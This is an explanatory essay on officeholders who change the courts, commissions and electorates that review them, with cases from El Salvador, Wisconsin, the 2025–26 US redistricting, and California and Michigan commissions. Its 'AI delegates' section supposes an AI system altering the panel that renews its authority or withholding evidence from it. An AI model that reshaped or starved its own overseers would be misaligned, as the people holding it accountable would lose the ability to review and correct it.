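# Officeholders reshaping the bodies that decide whether they stay in power

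## Reviewing bodies and five ways to change them

On 1 May 2021, its first day in office, El Salvador's new Legislative Assembly removed the five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber and replaced them with loyalists of President Nayib Bukele's party, which controlled the Assembly. The judges declared the move unconstitutional, but police escorted the replacements to their offices anyway, according to El Faro's *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General* (2021).

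People in office have often changed the bodies that judge them. The *incumbent* is the person, party or, in principle, machine whose authority is under review. The *renewal decision* extends, changes or ends that authority, and the *reviewing body* is the people or institution whose decision or evidence settles it. El Salvador's Constitutional Chamber rules on what the constitution permits, including who may stand for office, but it does not choose the president, so the change of judges affected Bukele's tenure indirectly.

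The case for granting power for a period and then reviewing it is old. In *Federalist, no. 57*, a 1788 defence of the proposed US House of Representatives, Madison listed several things that might keep a representative honest, including gratitude, pride and ambition, and judged them all insufficient without frequent elections. He argued that elections would force members "to anticipate the moment when their power is to cease", and that only faithful service would earn them another term.

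Economists now separate two benefits in that argument (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, *Accountability and Information in Elections*, 2017). Review gives politicians an incentive to work harder, and it gives voters a chance to keep the good ones. The two can conflict, because stronger incentives can make it harder for voters to learn what kind of politician they have. Among US governors, the incentive seems to matter more. *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (2017) found that the possibility of re-election raised effort significantly, while the selection effect was positive but weaker. The estimated gain to voters from allowing a second term was 4.2 percent.

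When an incumbent picks the reviewers, both benefits are lost. Renewal no longer depends on conduct, so the incumbent loses the incentive to behave well, and a favourable verdict no longer reveals anything about the incumbent's quality. The legal maxim against this is *nemo iudex in sua causa*, which means that no one should be judge in their own case.

Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim a misleading half-truth, since public law routinely lets officials judge their own cases. Many legislatures draw their own districts and rule on their own members' qualifications. Often no impartial body is available, because the politicians whom an "independent" commission will check set it up and may later undo it. In 2011, Arizona's governor and state senate fired the chair of the independent districting commission, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. Avoiding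 self-judgment can also sacrifice too much expertise or independence. Vermeule would have designers ask whether a conflict of interest can be avoided and, if so, whether avoiding it does more good than harm.

This rules out the simplest standard, under which any influence of incumbents over their reviewers would be illegitimate. In many countries, for example, presidents appoint judges under accepted rules. But the same point does much less to justify an incumbent who changes the reviewing body in time to affect the next renewal decision. Legislators' knowledge of their districts may be a reason to let them draw the lines, but it is hardly a reason to let them time the redrawing around their own re-election.

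### Four kinds of reviewing body

Reviewing bodies differ in how directly they affect the renewal decision. Voters make it themselves, subject only to the rules on who votes, where they vote, and how votes become seats.

Courts that rule on eligibility decide whether the incumbent may run at all, and they have rarely stopped one from evading a term limit. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traced 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards and found that about a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay. Courts played some part in 30 percent of the successful attempts. In Bolivia, Evo Morales stacked the highest court with sympathetic judges who were willing to reinterpret the term limit. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court halted an attempt; Niger's tried and failed. Presidents who sought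 to amend the constitution failed 40 percent of the time, whereas those who asked a court to interpret the limit away failed once. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of going to court, since a president facing a hostile court would not choose that route. Still, an amendment is a public event that opponents can organise against, and a judgment gives them less opportunity to do so.

Election commissions run the vote, and in some places separate commissions draw the districts. Both can influence who wins, though they don't choose the winner themselves. Khaitan (2021), in *Guarantor Institutions*, argues that such bodies need independence from the ruling party, and he notes that newer constitutions often give opposition parties a significant say in appointing their members. He cites the jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that no institution is less suited to guarding a limit on power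 than the one it restrains, because that institution has the best legal opportunity and the strongest motive to break it. But moving elections out of politicians' hands does not by itself guarantee good results (essay on Verfassungsblog, 2026, drawing on Khaitan).

Watchdogs, such as auditors, inspectors and investigators, are furthest from the decision, because they only supply evidence to the voters, legislators or courts who make it. Khaitan distinguishes the capacity to speak from the capacity to act, and a watchdog that can only publish its findings depends on others to act on them. An incumbent who gets rid of a watchdog leaves the deciders in place but deprives them of evidence. *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law*, on the legal blog Take Care, discusses President Trump's dismissal of James Comey, the FBI director. It argues that even a president who knows he is innocent makes himself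 judge in his own case when he fires the official investigating him.

### The five levers

A reviewing body's *composition* is who sits on it, how many members it has and how they were chosen. The fullest catalogue of ways to change it concerns courts. In *Comparative Court-Packing*, Kosař and Šipulová (2022) sorted cases from around the world into expanding a court, emptying it, and swapping its judges for more loyal ones. They define *court-packing* as a change of composition that breaks with the existing rules, that somebody actively brings about, and that creates a new majority or restricts the old one. Filling a seat under the usual procedure after a judge dies or voluntarily retires does not count.

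Widened to take in voters, commissions and watchdogs, the catalogue comes to five levers:

- Changing the number of seats. Argentina's President Carlos Menem enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990, which gave him four seats to fill at once.
- Removing members. The governments of Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Jarosław Kaczyński in Poland lowered the retirement age for judges, a seemingly neutral way to clear out inconvenient ones.
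- Changing who selects the members. India took the Chief Justice off the panel that appoints election commissioners and put a cabinet minister on it, so that the executive now outvotes the remaining member two to one, as the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Captive Guardians* describes.
- Redrawing who may vote. Legislators who draw their own districts can *gerrymander* them, placing the lines so that one party wins more seats than its votes would otherwise bring.
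- Cutting the body's information, money or powers. A government can slash a court's budget, or take a class of disputes out of its jurisdiction.

Kosař and Šipulová treat the last of these as a separate practice, since the same judges stay on the bench. The difference may not matter much to an incumbent facing review. The framers of the US Constitution worried about money in particular. When they debated whether the states should pay members of Congress, Alexander Hamilton objected that "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid", a remark that Vermeule quotes. The Constitution also forbids cutting a federal judge's pay while the judge is in office.

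### A vote of three to two

Suppose a panel of five decides by majority whether an incumbent keeps its authority, and two members would renew it while three would end it. Each of the five ways to change the panel can reverse the result without any of these members changing their mind.

| Lever | What the incumbent's side does | Votes to renew | Votes to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2 | 3 |
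| Number of seats | Adds two seats and fills both with supporters | 4 | 3 |
| Removal | Dismisses one opponent and seats a supporter | 3 | 2 |
| Selectors | Hands the choice of members to an ally, who picks a supporter when an opponent's term ends | 3 | 2 |
| Who may vote | Treats the five as voters in a district, and moves the boundary so that one opponent votes next door and a supporter from next door votes here | 3 | 2 |
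| Powers | Raises the number of votes needed to end the authority from three to four | 2 | 3, one short |

Of these methods, replacement requires changing the fewest seats. An incumbent who trails by one vote must add two friendly members, or expel two hostile ones without replacing them, but needs to replace only one hostile member with a friendly one. On a panel with an odd number of members who all vote, an incumbent trailing by *m* votes must add *m* + 1 friendly members or replace (*m* + 1)/2 hostile ones. Expansion is nevertheless the most common form of court-packing. Kosař and Šipulová suggest this is because it leaves every sitting judge in post and so looks more compatible with the rule of law.

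The incumbent doesn't need a majority on the whole panel either. Many courts send cases to smaller chambers, and a chamber of three drawn from this panel could include both of the incumbent's supporters and only one opponent. Hugo Chávez enlarged Venezuela's Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 in a way that gave him a majority in every chamber, including the one for elections.

An officeholder can also stop a body from working at all. Slovakia's Constitutional Court had to operate for part of 2019 with four of its thirteen judges because parliament and the president could not agree on a list of candidates. If an incumbent's authority continues until the body votes to end it, a body that cannot meet protects the incumbent as well as a friendly one would. If the authority lapses unless the body renews it, the incumbent needs a body that can still vote.

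Changing a reviewing body is different from persuading it. A review invites an incumbent to argue its record, and a panel of fixed membership can weigh the argument, hear the other side and refuse. Changing the panel makes the quality of the argument irrelevant. Two practices are close to the boundary between the two. Pressure on sitting members, including a threat to enlarge their court, may shift votes without altering a single seat, and Kosař and Šipulová class it separately from changes of composition. Withholding information can also shift votes, since a member who would have voted to end the authority after reading an audit may vote to renew it if the audit never arrives. Nobody has persuaded her and her standards are the same, but she has less information to judge by.

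### AI delegates

An *AI delegate* is an AI system with authority to act or decide for others, either for a limited period or until someone revokes that authority. The term excludes ordinary automation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses "delegation" only for tasks above the level of a simple subroutine, and treats it as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work.

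Technical designs already include both ways of ending a grant, expiry and revocation. Under the scheme in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a human owner issues the agent a credential that expires at a set time, and can revoke it sooner if the agent behaves maliciously. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with software agents that operate a person's online accounts, makes revocability part of the definition, on the ground that delegation without it begins to resemble a transfer of the account. One of the forms listed in *Overlaying Governance* (2026) is valid only if a set number of people out of a larger group approve it. That group is a small reviewing body, so, as with the five-member panel, adding or removing approvers or changing the number required can change the result even when no one's opinion changes.

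These designs assume that someone other than the delegate sets the delegate's limits. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) includes this assumption in its formal account, where the mandate defines what the agent may do and does not depend on the agent's policy (the rule it uses to choose its actions). An incumbent who reshapes a reviewing body violates the same condition.

No AI delegate today is known to have formal power to appoint its own reviewers. The closest real case is SKAI, a neural network that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented in October 2025 as a voting member of its board (*First in the Region*, 2025). SKAI votes on matters such as the fund's strategy and finances (Marabai, *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, 2025), and it has since taken part in a board meeting. But the fund's sole shareholder elected a new board member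 in April 2026, according to a stock exchange notice (KASE, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed*, 2026), so SKAI's vote on the board does not let it choose the board's members. Albania's AI "minister", Diella, is a more distant case, because the broadcaster DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role.

The political cases are therefore evidence about mechanisms, not precedents. Votes are counted the same way whoever the incumbent is, but motive and opportunity may not carry over to AI systems. A president has a party, a legislative majority and a career to protect. Whether an AI system would have any incentive to influence its reviewers needs a separate argument.

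### Four questions for every case

Cases can be compared by which method the incumbent's side used, who had to consent, how soon the change took effect, and whether the incumbent stayed in power. The method matters because a safeguard against one may not protect against another. A rule against dismissing judges would not have stopped Menem, who enlarged his court without dismissing anyone.

Whose consent a change required shows how difficult the rules made it at the time. El Salvador's constitution allows the dismissal of Supreme Court judges only for causes specified by law, and requires the votes of two-thirds of lawmakers to elect or dismiss them, The Independent reported. Bukele's party had just won 56 of the 84 seats, exactly two-thirds, so it could reach that threshold without other parties' votes. *The Federalist 53* (1788), published under the pen name Publius, distinguished between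 a constitution that the government cannot alter and a law that it can. It gave the example of the British Parliament, which replaced three-year terms with seven-year ones and, by the same act, kept its sitting members in place four years beyond the term for which the people had elected them.

Whether a change serves the officeholders who made it or their successors depends on its timing. The European Union nearly doubled its General Court, from 28 judges to 54. Kosař and Šipulová do not call this court-packing, because the increase took several years and the politicians behind it had left office before they could benefit. In El Salvador, legislators voted to fire and replace the constitutional chamber's judges in a single long session, as Webber (2021) reported in *In El Salvador, new legislative assembly dismisses all constitutional chamber judges*.

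The outcome needs its own question because capturing a reviewing body does not guarantee that the officeholder will stay in power. Judges whom a leader appoints to secure a loyal majority sometimes refuse to be loyal. In the survey by Versteeg and colleagues, about a third of the presidents who tried to outstay their terms, by whatever method, failed, the vast majority because they met widespread popular resistance.

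## Legislators who draw the districts: Wisconsin and the redistricting of 2025 and 2026

In most US states, the legislature draws the electoral districts, including its own, and redraws them every ten years, after the census. Legislators can therefore choose which voters will judge them. Wisconsin is a direct case because the party that passed the 2011 map then sought to keep its own majority in elections held under it. The congressional redistricting of 2025 and 2026 is less direct because state legislators changed the electorates of their party's members of Congress rather than their own. Republicans did so at the urging of a president who wanted to keep his party's majority in the House of Representatives.

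### Packing, cracking and wasted votes

Mapmakers have two basic techniques. *Packing* puts the other side's voters into a few districts, which that side wins overwhelmingly. *Cracking* spreads the rest over many districts, where they narrowly lose.

Take five districts of 100 voters each. Party A has 200 supporters and party B has 300, but A draws the map.

| District | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
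|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 49 | A |
| 2 | 51 | 49 | A |
| 3 | 51 | 49 | A |
| 4 | 24 | 76 | B |
| 5 | 23 | 77 | B |
| Total | 200 | 300 | A wins three, B wins two |

This map cracks 147 of B's voters across districts 1 to 3 and packs the other 153 into districts 4 and 5. A wins a majority of the seats with 40 percent of the vote.

The *efficiency gap*, which the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos and the political scientist Eric McGhee proposed as a test for gerrymandering, measures the imbalance by counting wasted votes. A vote counts as wasted if it goes to a loser, or if it adds to a winner's total beyond half the votes in the district. A wastes one vote in each district it wins and all 47 in the districts it loses, which makes 50. B wastes 147 votes where it loses, plus 26 and 27 where it wins, which makes 200. The efficiency gap is the difference divided by all the votes:

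(200 − 50) / 500 = 30%

If every district casts the same number of votes, the gap in a party's favour reduces to a formula that needs only two totals:

gap = (seat share − 50%) − 2 × (vote share − 50%)

For A, this gives 10 + 20, again 30 percent. A party with 55 percent of the vote has a gap of zero when it wins 60 percent of the seats, so a gap of zero does not require proportional results.

A's map is efficient because it leaves A no votes to spare. If two voters in each district switch from A to B, A loses districts 1, 2 and 3 by 49 to 51 and wins no districts at all. A more cautious mapmaker might have given A two districts at 60 to 40 and conceded the other three.

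| Voters per district who switch from A to B | A's seats with three 51–49 districts | A's seats with two 60–40 districts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

American analysts call a gerrymander that loses seats for the side that drew it a *dummymander*. A's greedy map is a dummymander after a small swing, because the cautious map would have saved two seats. After a very large swing it isn't one, because A would have lost all its seats on either map.

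### Wisconsin's Assembly

Wisconsin Republicans won the governorship and both houses of the legislature in 2010, and in 2011 they passed a new legislative map without needing any Democratic votes. In the first election under that map, in 2012, Democratic candidates for the Assembly, the lower house, won a majority of the vote but only 39 of the 99 seats. In 2018 they won a slightly larger majority of the vote but only 36 seats.

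| Election | Republican vote | Democratic vote | Republican seats | Democratic seats | Efficiency gap in Republicans' favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 46.2% | 52.4% | 60 | 39 | 17% |
| 2018 | 44.8% | 53.0% | 63 | 36 | 22% |
| 2022 | 53.6% | 44.6% | 64 | 35 | 6% |
| 2024 (new map) | 50.5% | 48.7% | 54 | 45 | 3% |

The last column is a rough estimate that applies the short formula to the two parties' votes. A party that fields no candidate in a district gets no votes there, however many supporters it has. Voters who challenged the map in court allowed for this and put the 2012 figure at about 13 percent. Uncontested seats also make the 2022 result look less skewed than it was. That year Wisconsin re-elected a Democratic governor by about three points, while Republicans won 64 Assembly seats.

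Most of the Republicans' earlier advantage probably came from the district lines, though some came from geography. Wisconsin Democrats cluster in Milwaukee and Madison, so even a neutral map would pack some of them into heavily Democratic districts. But they still clustered there in 2024, when a different map and a nearly even vote produced a nearly even chamber.

Wisconsin Republicans lost control of the district lines through the governorship and the state Supreme Court, whose members are elected statewide and so are not affected by redistricting. Tony Evers, a Democrat who became governor in 2019, vetoed the map the legislature passed after the 2020 census, but the Supreme Court, which then had a conservative majority, eventually adopted it for 2022. In April 2023 voters elected a new justice, Janet Protasiewicz, which ended the conservative majority. That December the court struck the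 map down by four votes to three in *Clarke v. Wisconsin Elections Commission*.

The ruling rested on the Wisconsin constitution's requirement that each district consist of contiguous territory, not on party advantage. At least 50 of the 99 Assembly districts included detached pieces. Republican legislators faced the prospect of a map chosen by the court, so they passed one that Evers had proposed, and he signed it in February 2024.

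Republicans kept the Assembly that autumn, this time with a majority of the vote. In November 2026 Democrats won 53 of the 99 seats. They also took the Senate, giving them both houses for the first time in 18 years, according to *Democrats flip Wisconsin Legislature, setting up single-party control* (Johnson, 2026). The national mood helped them, but it had also helped them in 2018, when 53 percent of the vote on the old map left them 14 seats short of a majority. Court-packing schemes often fail to keep their makers in power, but the 2011 map kept Republicans in the majority through at least two elections in which most voters chose the other party. That ended only after the membership of a court changed. Democrats now hold the same combination of offices that Republicans held in 2011.

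### *Rucho* and the turn to state courts

Wisconsin's Democrats had tried the federal courts first. A three-judge panel struck down the 2011 map in 2016, but in 2018 the US Supreme Court sent the case back because the plaintiffs had not shown that the map injured them in their own districts. A year later, the Court ruled in *Rucho v. Common Cause* that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering.

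*Rucho* dealt with a Republican map in North Carolina and a Democratic one in Maryland. A North Carolina legislator in charge of the map had openly proposed drawing it to elect ten Republicans and three Democrats, explaining that he did not think eleven and two was possible. The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal judges cannot decide whether a map is too partisan. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that some partisanship in districting is lawful, that the Constitution supplies no measure of how much is too much, and that judges who picked a threshold would be making a political choice. He did not defend excessive partisanship, and he pointed to state constitutions, independent commissions and Congress as possible sources of a remedy.

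Justice Elena Kagan answered in dissent that a usable measure already existed. A computer can draw thousands of maps that follow a state's own rules and ignore party, and a court can then see how much the enacted map differs from them. An expert had drawn 3,000 such maps for North Carolina, and every one would have sent at least one more Democrat to Congress than the enacted map did. Kagan also doubted that legislators who owe their seats to a gerrymander would abolish it.

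State courts did take up the question, but in North Carolina, as in Wisconsin, the answer changed when the court's majority did. Trende (2026) describes the North Carolina case in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?* In 2022 the state's Supreme Court struck down a Republican map and imposed one drawn by court-appointed experts, which produced seven seats for each party. Voters then replaced the court's Democratic majority with a Republican one. The court reversed itself and ruled that judges could not decide the issue, and the legislature drew a map that gave Republicans ten of the 14 seats.

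### Redrawing Congress before the 2026 election

Republicans won the House in 2024 by 220 seats to 215, and the president's party usually loses seats at the midterm. In the summer of 2025 Donald Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw the state's congressional districts, five years before the next census. States had very rarely redrawn districts mid-decade for party advantage. Democratic legislators left Texas to deny the state House a quorum, and the special session expired. Governor Greg Abbott called another, and on 29 August he signed a map with five new Republican-leaning districts.

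A federal court in El Paso barred the map in November as an illegal racial gerrymander. In December the Supreme Court let Texas use it, by six votes to three, partly because the lower court had intervened in a primary campaign already under way. Ohio's Supreme Court had reasoned the same way in 2022, when it found the state's map unlawful but let that year's election go ahead on it because primary voting had begun. A legislature that redraws districts late can thus use a map for one election even if it later loses in court.

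Missouri and North Carolina followed Texas, each with a map that targeted one Democratic seat. Ohio's constitution already required a new map, and a bipartisan panel agreed on one that improved Republican chances in two seats. California's voters approved a Democratic map through Proposition 50, and a Utah judge imposed a map with a safe Democratic seat. Virginia's voters also approved a Democratic plan in a referendum, but the state's Supreme Court voided it.

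On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana v. Callais* that Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 does not require states to draw districts in which minority voters form the majority. Earlier decisions had read the Act as requiring them in some circumstances. Black voters in the South mostly support Democrats, so the ruling allowed Republican legislatures to break up safe Democratic seats. Florida passed a new map at once, and Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama did so within about five weeks. Louisiana suspended its congressional primary to allow for the new map, after officials had sent out some postal ballots. *Callais* also compounds the effect of *Rucho*, because a state accused of drawing districts by race can reply that it drew them by party, and no federal court will strike down a map for that reason.

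Not every legislature adopted a new map. In December 2025, 21 Republicans in Indiana's Senate joined all ten Democrats to reject one, even though Trump had threatened to support primary challengers against them. Five of those Republicans lost their primaries the following spring. In Missouri, opponents of the new map gathered more than 300,000 signatures to force a referendum. After several conflicting court orders, the state held its 2026 election under the old districts, and more than 60 percent of voters rejected the new ones the same day.

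Some of the resistance came from a conflict of interest within the party. To create an extra Republican seat, a mapmaker has to take Republican voters from districts that already have plenty, and the members who hold those districts bear the risk. Rodden's *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?* describes worries about overstretched districts as central to the failure of redistricting in Indiana, Nebraska, Kansas and South Carolina. Wisconsin's legislators drew their own districts and had good reason to leave a margin of safety, while those who drew the congressional maps of 2025 and 2026 were mostly putting other people's seats at risk.

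By June 2026 Republicans thought the new maps could bring them as many as 16 extra seats in eight states, while Democrats hoped to gain six in two states (Lieb, 2026, *Republicans won the redistricting battle*). If both parties were right, Republicans would have a net gain of about ten seats. Stephanopoulos estimated that Republicans were favoured in roughly nine extra seats.

Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) estimated that Democrats needed to improve on Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 3.1 points to win a House majority before the redrawing, and by 4.9 points after it. By this estimate, the maps could decide who controlled the House only if the Democratic improvement fell between those two figures, a range of 1.8 points.

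The November result fell far outside that range. Democrats won the national House vote by 56.3 percent to 42.1 percent, after losing it by 2.6 points in 2024. They took at least 260 of the 435 seats, so the maps did not keep the Republican majority in power.

### Did the maps backfire?

Within days, the two parties' analysts disagreed about whether the maps had helped Republicans at all. Republicans had lost many of the seats they had redrawn for themselves. Cameron (2026) reported in *Why Republican redistricting flopped* that they lost all nine redrawn districts that the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, had rated as toss-ups or tilting towards the Democrats.

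The National Democratic Redistricting Committee declared victory the morning after the election. Its president, Bisognano (2026), wrote in *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump's Gerrymandering Scheme* that Republicans had aimed to gain 16 seats from the maps they drew but had a net loss of 11 in the same states.

But the count mixes two things. Write S(map, year) for the number of seats Republicans win when the voters of a given year vote on a given map. A before-and-after comparison then has two parts:

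S(new, 2026) − S(old, 2024) = [S(new, 2026) − S(old, 2026)] + [S(old, 2026) − S(old, 2024)]

The first bracket is the effect of the maps. The second is the effect of voters turning against Republicans, who would therefore have lost seats on any map. The committee's tally is roughly the left-hand side, so it counts the whole national swing as an effect of the maps. It even includes a lost seat in Missouri, where the new map was not in force.

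To isolate the first bracket, an analyst has to estimate how the voters of 2026 would have divided the seats on the 2024 maps. In *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, written for the election news site Votebeat, Rakich (2026) found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have on those maps. Redrawing helped them in Texas and Florida, but North Carolina's new map was perhaps a dummymander.

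Trende, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compared each district's 2026 result with its 2024 presidential margin, took the median change across the state, and applied it to the districts of the old map. In North Carolina the median swing against Republicans was about 17.4 points. That swing appeared to give Democrats ten of the 14 seats on the new map, and would have given them ten on the old map too.

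| State | Gain expected, per Lieb | Net change, per Bisognano | What the old map would have done, per Trende |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republicans 5 | Republicans lose 1 | Republicans probably lose the same two seats and do not gain the 32nd district |
| Florida | Republicans 4 | None | Republicans no better off, and perhaps two seats worse |
| Ohio | Republicans 2 | Republicans lose 3 | No estimate |
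| North Carolina | Republicans 1 | Republicans lose 6 | The same 10–4 Democratic result |
| Tennessee | Republicans 1 | None | Republicans keep the 4th district and do not gain the 9th, so no net difference |
| Alabama | Republicans 1 | None | Republicans no better off |
| Louisiana | Republicans 1 | None yet | Republicans probably one seat worse, depending on a December vote |
| Missouri | Republicans 1 | Republicans lose 1 | No estimate; the state voted on the old map |
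| California | Democrats 5 | Democrats gain 5 | Republicans fall from nine seats to five or four in any case |
| Utah | Democrats 1 | Democrats gain 1 | Republicans could have lost three seats |

Democrats in Utah won the lawsuit over the state's map but may have ended up with fewer seats as a result. The court-ordered map packed Salt Lake City's Democrats into one district, which guaranteed them a seat but left the other three districts heavily Republican. The old map had split the city among all four districts, and a swing as large as the one in 2026 might have cost Republicans three of them.

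Comparing the results with the old maps is the right way to judge what the redrawing did, but it rests on assumptions that nobody can test directly. It assumes that one statewide swing fits every district, and that the same people would have voted for the same party under either map. Trende notes that representatives facing unfamiliar voters may have lost some of their personal following, and that *Callais* may have raised Black turnout in some states. The redrawing may also have angered voters and added to the national swing, as Bisognano's memo maintains. In each case, the swing that Trende applies to the old maps would already include some damage done by the redrawing or the ruling, so his method would make the new maps look more successful than they were. The method could also err in the other direction, because incumbents who survived on the new lines might have faced stronger challengers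 on the old ones.

A second difficulty is deciding which events to assume never happened. California redrew its districts in response to Texas, so without the new Texas map there would probably have been no Proposition 50. This choice matters less if Trende is right that California's Republicans were heading for four or five seats regardless.

On balance, the evidence is against a general backfire. The maps seem to have saved Republicans a few seats, well short of the ten or so they had hoped for and far too few to hold the House. As in the toy example, Republicans had spread their support more thinly, but the swing was so large that it would also have taken many of the seats they had previously thought safe.

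One bad election is also a poor guide to how much a party gains from controlling the map. *Political Control Over Redistricting and the Partisan Balance in Congress* (Coriale, Kolliner and Kaplan, 2025) estimates the gain from two decades of US elections. When Republicans could redraw a state's congressional districts alone, their share of House seats rose by 8.2 percentage points over the next three elections. The paper finds a significant effect for Democrats only in large states, partly because an opposing governor more often stood in their way. The maps of 2025 and 2026 may yet help Republicans in the same way, as Trende expects, if the maps survive and 2028 or 2030 is a worse year for Democrats. Democrats took full control of several more state governments in November, and Bisognano's committee is already preparing to help them redraw.

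### Are there fewer close races?

A gerrymander can weaken review without changing which party wins a majority. The holder of a safe seat has little to fear from the general election, which provides little of the incentive Madison expected.

Simulation is the best available way to measure this, because it separates the mapmakers' choices from geography. *Widespread partisan gerrymandering mostly cancels nationally, but reduces electoral competition* (Kenny, McCartan, Simko and colleagues, 2023) used the technique Kagan had described to study the congressional maps drawn after the 2020 census. It generated many alternative maps for each state by computer, under that state's rules, and compared the enacted maps with this nonpartisan baseline. Republican and Democratic gerrymanders largely offset each other, leaving Republicans about two extra seats on average. The loss of competition did not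 cancel out, because gerrymanders by either party reduced the number of close races. They also made the House as a whole less responsive to shifts in the national vote.

Kosuke Imai, a statistician who worked on that study, expected the same of the later maps. He told Cameron before the 2026 election that gerrymandering reduces competition even when the party behind it loses seats, and that Republicans would do worse without the new maps. The New York Times and Politico had also reported a fall in the number of competitive districts, counting a district as safe if Trump or Harris won it by more than ten points in 2024.

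Rodden, a political scientist, objected that this measure assumes every future election will resemble 2024. He replaced the 2024 presidential vote with the average of all statewide elections from 2016 to 2024, and the trend reversed in three states.

| State | Competitive districts by the 2024 vote, old map to new | Competitive districts by 2016–2024 averages, old map to new |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 to 0 | 2 to 4 |
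| Florida | 5 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| North Carolina | Not given | 3 to 4 |

The averages showed no change in Ohio, Missouri and Tennessee. Rodden also noticed that the mapmakers had aimed for districts at least 55 percent Republican by the 2024 figures, which left many seats just above that line. He warned that a large enough swing would make all of those seats competitive, and the swing in November was large enough to do so.

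His analysis compares new gerrymanders with the old ones they replaced, several of which were already aggressive. It uses no simulations or neutral baseline, so it doesn't contradict the finding that gerrymandering reduces competition relative to a neutral map. It does suggest that a party already holding most of a state's seats can usually gain more only by making some of its own less safe.

### The Curley effect

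Incumbents can also keep district lines as they are and change who lives inside them. James Michael Curley served four terms as mayor of Boston between 1914 and 1950. The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued in *The Curley Effect* (2005) that he used wasteful spending on his poor Irish supporters and inflammatory rhetoric against richer Protestants to encourage the Protestants to leave the city. Boston stagnated, but Curley repeatedly won back the mayor's office.

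Suppose 45 of a city's 100 voters support the mayor and 55 oppose him. If 11 opponents move to the suburbs, he wins by 45 to 44 without persuading anyone. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a leader can gain from making the city poorer if the damage falls mainly on opponents and they find it easier to leave than to stay and vote him out. In ordinary models of elections, he would lose votes. Leaving a city is easier than leaving a country, since a Bostonian could escape Curley by moving a few miles. Their other examples include Detroit under Coleman Young and, on a national scale, Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe.

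A mayor who drives out richer residents to stay in power needs nobody's consent, and there is no map for a court to strike down. This strategy is also much harder to prove than a gerrymander. Glaeser and Shleifer relied on a model and historical cases, but richer residents left many American cities for the suburbs in the twentieth century, including cities whose mayors wanted them to stay.

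## Redistricting commissions in California, Michigan and Virginia

In *Rucho*, Justice Kagan doubted that legislators who owe their seats to a gerrymander would abolish it. Voters in California and Michigan bypassed their legislatures with ballot initiatives that gave citizen commissions the power to draw districts. California's initiatives passed in 2008 and 2010, and Michigan's passed in 2018. Virginia's legislature proposed a commission itself, which voters approved in 2020, but the proposal reserved half the commission's seats for legislators.

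The reform directly affects whether state legislators stay in power, because they no longer draw their own districts. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 affected this less directly, because the legislatures of California and Virginia tried to take back the power to draw congressional districts but not their own.

### California: screening, strikes and a draw

California's constitution asks for a commission "independent from legislative influence", a phrase that appears in Common Cause's *California Redistricting Law* (2019). Selection begins in each year ending in nine, under the California Government Code's *Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process* (2021), and has six steps:

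1. The State Auditor invites applications from all registered voters.
2. The auditor removes people with conflicts of interest. Applicants fail if they or their immediate family have, in the past ten years, held or sought federal or state office, worked for a party or campaign, lobbied, or served as legislative staff.
3. A panel of three auditors picks the 60 best-qualified applicants: 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 who belong to neither party.
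4. The four party leaders in the legislature may each strike two names from each group, or 24 in all.
5. The auditor draws eight members at random from those who remain: three Democrats, three Republicans and two others. At the first draw, in 2010, she used a spinning wire basket and lottery balls, according to the Associated Press' *Lottery Selects Group To Draw Calif. District Maps*.
6. Those eight choose the other six, which brings the commission to five Democrats, five Republicans and four others.

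Legislators act openly only at the fourth step. In 2020 their leaders used all their strikes, removing 24 of the 60 names, according to the California Citizens Redistricting Commission's *Final Six Members of 2020 Citizens Redistricting Commission Selected* (2020). But one party's two leaders can remove at most four of the 20 people in any group, and they cannot add anyone.

Officeholders also have less visible ways to influence the California commission, both before and after its members are chosen. The governor appoints the State Auditor from a shortlist that a legislative committee draws up. Once the commission is sitting, incumbents can try to influence the testimony it hears. ProPublica's *How Democrats Fooled California's Redistricting Commission* (2011) reported that Democratic members of Congress had organised seemingly independent local witnesses to ask for district lines that suited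 them.

Under the California Government Code, the legislature may amend the rules for selecting commissioners only by a two-thirds vote of each house, and only in words the commission has recommended. It may not amend them at all in years ending in nine, zero or one, when the state is choosing commissioners and drawing maps. These limits do not apply to voters, who can amend the constitution.

### Michigan: a draw for every seat

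Michigan relies more on chance. Under the Constitution of Michigan's *Independent citizens redistricting commission for state legislative and congressional districts*, the secretary of state accepts applications from the public and also mails forms to 10,000 randomly chosen voters, with further mailings until enough people reply. Recent candidates, party officers, lobbyists and legislative staff cannot serve, nor can their parents, children or spouses. Members may not hold partisan office in the state for five years after their appointment, so a party cannot promptly reward a helpful commissioner with a seat.

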